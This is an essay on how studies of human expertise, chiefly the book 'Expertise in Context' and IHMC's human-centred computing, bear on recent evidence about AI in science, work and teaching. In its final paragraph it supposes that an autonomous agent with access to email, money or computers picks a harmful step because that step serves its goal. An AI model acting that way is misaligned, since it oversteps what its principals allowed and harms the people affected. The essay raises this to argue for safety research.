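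Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, address fringe science more directly. They gave one customised version of ChatGPT 5.1 ten fringe papers on gravitational waves, and another version ten on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. They told both to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. The ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the customised versions wrote just as fluently but mostly scored between 0 and 2.

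This is good evidence that someone can easily turn a language model into a convincing crank, but poor evidence that models cannot recognise fringe science. The models were instructed not to try, and the ordinary version gave the mainstream answers. In a more informative test, the same team asked a panel of models to write up a supposed discovery involving a neutron star of ten solar masses, about four times the possible maximum. Only one or two models caught this error, and none caught that the detector could not have picked up the star's supposed black hole partner.

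Experts also find scientific taste hard to put into words. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that some effect does not exist) unless asked to, though people do so more freely. This fits Minsky's point about negative knowledge. Existing models were also poor at predicting which ideas the experts would like. But when the researchers trained a fairly small model on the ratings, it matched the experts' judgements about as consistently as human peer reviewers do, without anyone having to explain their taste. This is a clear case of a machine acquiring something that an interviewer would have struggled to collect, although matching experts' ratings is not the same as having good ideas.

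### Unpublished problems and paid work

Testing a model on problems whose solutions nobody has published can rule out the possibility that it has simply read the answers. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for small findings that they had never written up, each of which would take a top expert in the field about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% of them in preliminary results in September 2026. When the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. These results are hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's statement that language models fail as soon as they are given new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing.

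A more famous case comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, so a trained member of the mathematical community was involved, but Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

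Collins has an answer to results of this kind in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including ones beyond any human, when they work in a closed space with fixed rules or clean data. He uses BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, to show what this leaves out. BACON found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out what counted as data. Collins thinks that scientists settle such questions as a community, often by inventing new language, and that a machine outside the community cannot join in.

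The Riemann proof does not refute this, since mathematicians already agreed on what would count as a proof. Nor does Raju's test, which used well-defined calculations. But Collins and Thorne also describe the sciences they consider open to computers as ones where progress is limited by time and resources and does not need creativity. That description fits the Riemann problem poorly, because mathematicians knew how to check a proof but for more than 160 years could not find one.

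Selmer Bringsjord's chapter, *An Argument for the Uncomputability of Infinitary Mathematical Expertise*, makes a different argument, based on systems of logic that allow infinitely long statements. Ordinary first-order logic can state that at most one thing has some property, or at most any other particular number, but it has no general way to state that only finitely many things have it. An infinitary logic can do so with an endless sentence saying that at most one thing has it, or at most two, or at most three, and so on forever. Proofs in such a logic can also have infinitely many steps. A computer works through finite strings of symbols one step at a time, so it could never finish writing out such a proof. Bringsjord therefore argues that mathematicians who are expert in this kind of reasoning do something that no program can do.

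The Riemann proof has little bearing on this argument. It is very long but finite, and nobody doubted that a computer can handle finite proofs. In principle, a program could generate every possible string of Lean and check each one until it reached a proof. The result instead settles whether a machine could find a hard proof in a reasonable time. But Bringsjord's argument has another weakness, which is that mathematicians cannot write out an infinite sentence either. They write "and so on", or a finite definition of the sentence, and prove things about it in a finite number of steps, which a computer can also check. The argument works only if mathematicians grasp the infinite object itself in a way that none of their written work captures. Perhaps they do, but it is hard to think of a way to test this.

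In astrophysics, the standards are less fixed. In November 2026, a widely shared post used Claude Opus 5.5 to list 872 "major errors" in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few that concerned papers he knew. The first supposed error was a claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. He also noticed that Claude's correction relied on a calibration that the field generally avoids because of its known uncertainties.

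Knowing which calibration to avoid is both negative expertise in Minsky's sense and community knowledge in Collins's. It took a member of the field, Torrey, to spot the problem. He did so quickly, but he checked only a few of the 872 entries. The uncertainties are well known, so they are presumably in print, and the model may have failed to apply knowledge that was available to it.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests a much wider range of skills. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

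The best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects, so an employer could not treat it as a replacement. Taking the 2.5% in October 2025 as a sign that this kind of skill needs a human upbringing would have looked like a mistake thirteen months later. But the index starts from a project that a client has already described, much as MYCIN's evaluation started from a written summary of the patient. A freelancer who has worked for the same client for years may know that the description leaves out what the client cares about, and the score does not measure whether an agent would find that out.

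## How did the book feed into IHMC's human-centred view of AI?

Ford, one of the editors of *Expertise in Context*, had argued since the mid-1990s that AI should not aim to take a professional's place, which is the standard the Remote Labor Index uses to score AI agents. He wanted machines that extend what people can do. With colleagues at IHMC, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, he built a research programme around that aim and called it human-centred computing. Many of the people behind the book joined the programme, but it is harder to show that the programme's ideas came from the book.

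### The same people, a few years later

In January 1997, three months before the book came out, NASA asked Ford to set up and direct a new centre for information technology at its Ames Research Center in California. He started a programme in human-centred computing there and returned to IHMC in 1999. Hoffman joined IHMC that year to lay out the programme's principles. Feltovich also went to work there, so all three editors ended up at the institute. Clancey joined later, and Hayes, who had written a chapter with Ford, also worked there. Ford and Hoffman have described human-centred computing as still directly tied to the study of expertise.

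But Ford had stated the programme's central idea before the book appeared. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), he and Hayes urged AI researchers to stop trying to imitate people and amplify their abilities instead. The programme's acknowledged forerunners include J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 about a partnership between people and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to augment the human intellect. When Ford, Hoffman and others collected a decade of essays on human-centred computing, they did not cite *Expertise in Context* in the introduction.

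This doesn't rule out influence, since people often fail to cite what they take for granted. But it seems more likely that the book and the programme both grew out of ideas Ford and his colleagues had in the early 1990s than that one produced the other. The study of experts probably contributed most to the programme's methods, because extending a skill requires first finding out how people use it.

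### Aeroplanes without beaks

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players, and a machine does well if the judge cannot tell it from a person. Hayes and Ford considered the test as a research goal and thought it a bad one. To pass, a machine would have to hide anything it did better than people. In one contest based on the test, the winning program sometimes inserted typing errors, then corrected them at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford call the result "an artificial con artist". The test also gives no credit for partial success, and its outcome depends heavily on how clever the judge is.

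They also objected on practical grounds that there is no shortage of humans. They preferred machines that amplify thinking as hydraulic power amplifies muscle. This led them to defend expert systems, which critics called "brittle" because the programs failed outside their own subject. Hayes and Ford's reply, which seems fair, is that nobody complains when other machines do only the job they were built for.

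Hayes and Ford's favourite comparison is with flight. For centuries, people tried to fly by copying birds, with feathers, flapping wings and sometimes a beak on the front. A 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still discussed flapping wings. The Wright brothers instead solved the problems of lift, stability, steering and power-to-weight ratio one at a time. Aeroplanes now fly much faster and higher than any bird, although they can't land on a branch. Hayes and Ford say that an aeroplane would fail a Turing test for flight, and that this would be a silly reason to call it a failure.

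The comparison is a good argument that a machine can be useful without working as people do, but it fits language models less well. Developers train these models to predict what people have written, which is a kind of imitation, and much of the models' usefulness comes from it. In 1995 Hayes and Ford wrote that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless", and that human conversation might always be beyond computers. Both statements look wrong now. But they also said that AI should use any method that works, and gave the example of translation programs that rely on statistics from large collections of text.

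### Glasses for the mind

Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) use glasses to explain their alternative in *Cognitive Orthoses*. Glasses extend a person's sight but don't resemble an eye. Strictly speaking, they are an orthosis, a device that corrects or amplifies an ability the person already has, whereas a prosthesis replaces a missing one. A cognitive orthosis corrects or amplifies thinking. Writing is an old example, because it stores information outside the head. Ford and colleagues see a particular opportunity to help people whose memory or reasoning has declined with age or after an injury.

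The programme draws three principles from glasses: transparency, unity and fit. Transparency means the wearer looks through the glasses without having to think about them. Unity means designers should treat the person and the device as one system and judge how well the two work together. Fit means the device has to suit its user, and Ford and colleagues think this matters more to performance than any other characteristic. Some devices fit nearly everybody because people are alike in the relevant way, while others, like prescription lenses, have to fit one individual.

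MYCIN shows why fit matters, since it gave sound advice to doctors who had no spare half hour to type in laboratory results. But a pair of glasses has one wearer, while a program in a clinic like the one Clancey described could suit each person individually and still make it harder for them to work together. Neither of the two kinds of fit in the 2015 article covers a group. The glasses example still takes context into account, as the book did, but mostly narrows it to one person and one device. Clancey was still involved at this point. The contents list of AI Magazine's *Vol. 36 No. 4* (2015), the issue in which the article appeared, names him as co-author of a companion editorial about AI "for, rather than instead of, the people".

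The idea that one can amplify people without imitating them also has a difficulty. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, uses the example of translation. Google Translate works alone and produces a finished text, which a person may then correct. A true orthosis would work alongside the translator, offering choices for difficult sentences and explaining an obscure allusion to a novel. To do this it would need to understand the translator's language, needs and some of their beliefs, so it would have to be more like a person than Google Translate is. Nirenburg adds that people working with such a system need to know how it reached its results. This need is in tension with the kind of transparency that glasses have, because translators who no longer notice the program won't check its work.

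### An expert's abilities for everybody else

In 1997 Ford and his colleagues made the bolder claim that cognitive prostheses can give non-experts the abilities of experts. This fits easily with Ford's view that knowledge consists of representations in the head. If the plumber takes his knowledge with him when he leaves the kitchen, someone might copy it into a device and leave the device for the customer.

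The claim is much harder to reconcile with the rest of the book. Ford, Agnew and Hayes argued that an expert is someone whom a constituency has selected, so a device cannot make its user an expert. A nurse with a perfect copy of MYCIN would know what to prescribe but would lack a doctor's authority to prescribe it. On Clancey's account, the nurse would also lack part of a doctor's ability, because MYCIN's rules left out the first suspicion of meningitis and much of a clinic's daily work.

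Perhaps the claim is best read as a claim about tasks. A device may let a non-expert do one thing that used to need an expert, such as choosing an antibiotic for a patient with known meningitis, without making that person an expert in infectious disease. This reading is more modest than "the abilities of experts" suggests, but such a device would still be very valuable where there is no specialist to ask.

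IHMC's work with experts fits the modest reading. Its researchers still elicit knowledge with concept maps, which Joseph Novak and colleagues devised at Cornell University in the 1970s to track changes in children's understanding of science. A concept map is a diagram in which labelled lines join concepts, and each linked pair can be read as a short statement, such as "sea breezes can trigger thunderstorms". The expert and the interviewer draw the map together, and the expert can see at once if something is wrong or missing. In Pensacola, Hoffman and colleagues made concept maps with navy weather forecasters to record the forecasters' knowledge of Gulf Coast weather.

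The main change since MYCIN is that people now use the recorded knowledge directly. The MYCIN team wrote rules for a program to apply, so a missing condition could lead to bad advice. A trainee forecaster who knows roughly what the job involves can fill in a good deal of what a concept map leaves out. This approach follows the book's warning against mistaking descriptions for knowledge. The old bottleneck remains, however, because the expert forecaster still has to put the knowledge into words.

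### Do people get better with AI?

Researchers have now tested many times whether AI improves people's results, as "amplification" implies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI did better on average than people alone, as Ford would expect, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task, and to make the result worse when the AI was better.

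A trial with doctors illustrates how this happens. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, yet access to it barely helped. The physicians had no training in how to use the program, so the problem looks like a poor fit between physician and program, which training might well improve.

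The best evidence for the 1997 claim comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced a program that suggested replies during chats. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, improving in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the program did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The company did not assign the program at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, but the sample is large.

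The program had learned from the company's own past conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it worked because it passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. In that sense the expertise was local to one company's customers and products, much as the book's contributors would have predicted, though they would not have expected a program to acquire it without anyone interviewing the best agents.

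Experts working in a setting they know well may gain much less from AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Becker and colleagues suspect that one reason for the slowdown was that the AI lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge of each project. AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown may well have gone. The mistaken belief is a more lasting worry, because people who can't tell whether a tool is helping them will struggle to judge how well it fits their work.

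Glasses also do not generally make the wearer's eyesight worse, whereas AI may weaken the abilities it assists. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but 17% worse than other students on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm. The psychological effects may go further, since StarTalk's *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna* describes an experiment in which students who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the least connectivity between parts of the brain. It is hard to tell from this how well they were thinking, so the exam results are better evidence.

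The Turkish trial supports Ford on an important point, because both chatbots used the same underlying model and the change in design removed most of the harm. But students who had used the hint-giving version did only about as well on the mathematics exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

### Amplifiers, teammates and rivals

In the 2015 article, Ford and colleagues also say that critics spent decades calling AI impossible and then, within about ten years, switched to calling it the greatest danger humanity had ever faced. They compare this with flight, which people called impossible while the Wright brothers were already demonstrating it, and which by the 1920s some wanted to ban by international agreement. They trace the fear of machines as rivals to the old ambition to build an artificial human. They argue that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was dangerous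 because it was "too human", not because it was too intelligent. If engineers build orthoses instead, they say, machines will become "our amplifiers and teammates".

Ford has kept to this view. In a later talk, described in *Video of Ken Ford's lecture on AI now available*, he disagreed with Elon Musk's warnings about killer robots and proposed reading "AI" as "amplified intelligence". In a more recent interview from the time of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, Your Brain Explained's *Will AI Products Save Humanity or Destroy It?*, he discussed why AI products may be misleading people more than they realise. A listener to IHMC's podcast STEM-Talk raised a similar concern in *Ken and Dawn weigh in on ChatGPT, ketamine, urolithin-A, rapamycin, and more* (2026), asking how far to trust chatbots after ChatGPT had sometimes denied that the commentator Charlie Kirk had been assassinated.

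The main objection to the 2015 conclusion is that it infers what will happen from what designers should aim for. Many companies aim to replace people, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest why an employer might agree to this. When the machine is better at a task, keeping a person involved can make the result worse. Nirenburg expects that as the technology improves, the choice between assisting people and replacing them will depend only on the needs of the application. If so, one company could use a model as an orthosis for its staff while another uses the same model to replace its staff.

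Makers also don't control what people do with an orthosis. Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text, is a fairly harmless kind of memory aid, and OpenAI warned against using it where mistakes would be dangerous. In STEM-Talk's *Ken and Dawn answer listener questions on AI, grip strength, ketamine, protein* (2025), a listener cites an Associated Press report that medical centres were using it anyway to transcribe consultations with patients, and that its transcripts sometimes included things nobody had said.

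The flight comparison is also less reassuring than Ford and colleagues suggest. Aeroplanes did turn out to be very useful, and airlines became safe after decades of accident investigations and regulation. But within twenty years of the 1920s campaigns to ban aeroplanes, people had also used them to bomb and destroy whole cities. The harm came from aeroplanes amplifying what their users wanted to do, not from any competition with humanity.

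Systems that act by themselves raise a further problem. An agent with a goal and access to email, money or other computers must choose its own steps between instructions, and it may choose a harmful one because that step serves the goal. Hayes and Ford suggested in 1995 that fears of superintelligence rest on imagining a machine with superhuman political ambition, but this worry doesn't require the agent to have any ambition. The same issue of AI Magazine opened with a letter from Stuart Russell and other AI researchers, calling for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. They also favoured AI that helps people, but they thought research was needed to ensure it.
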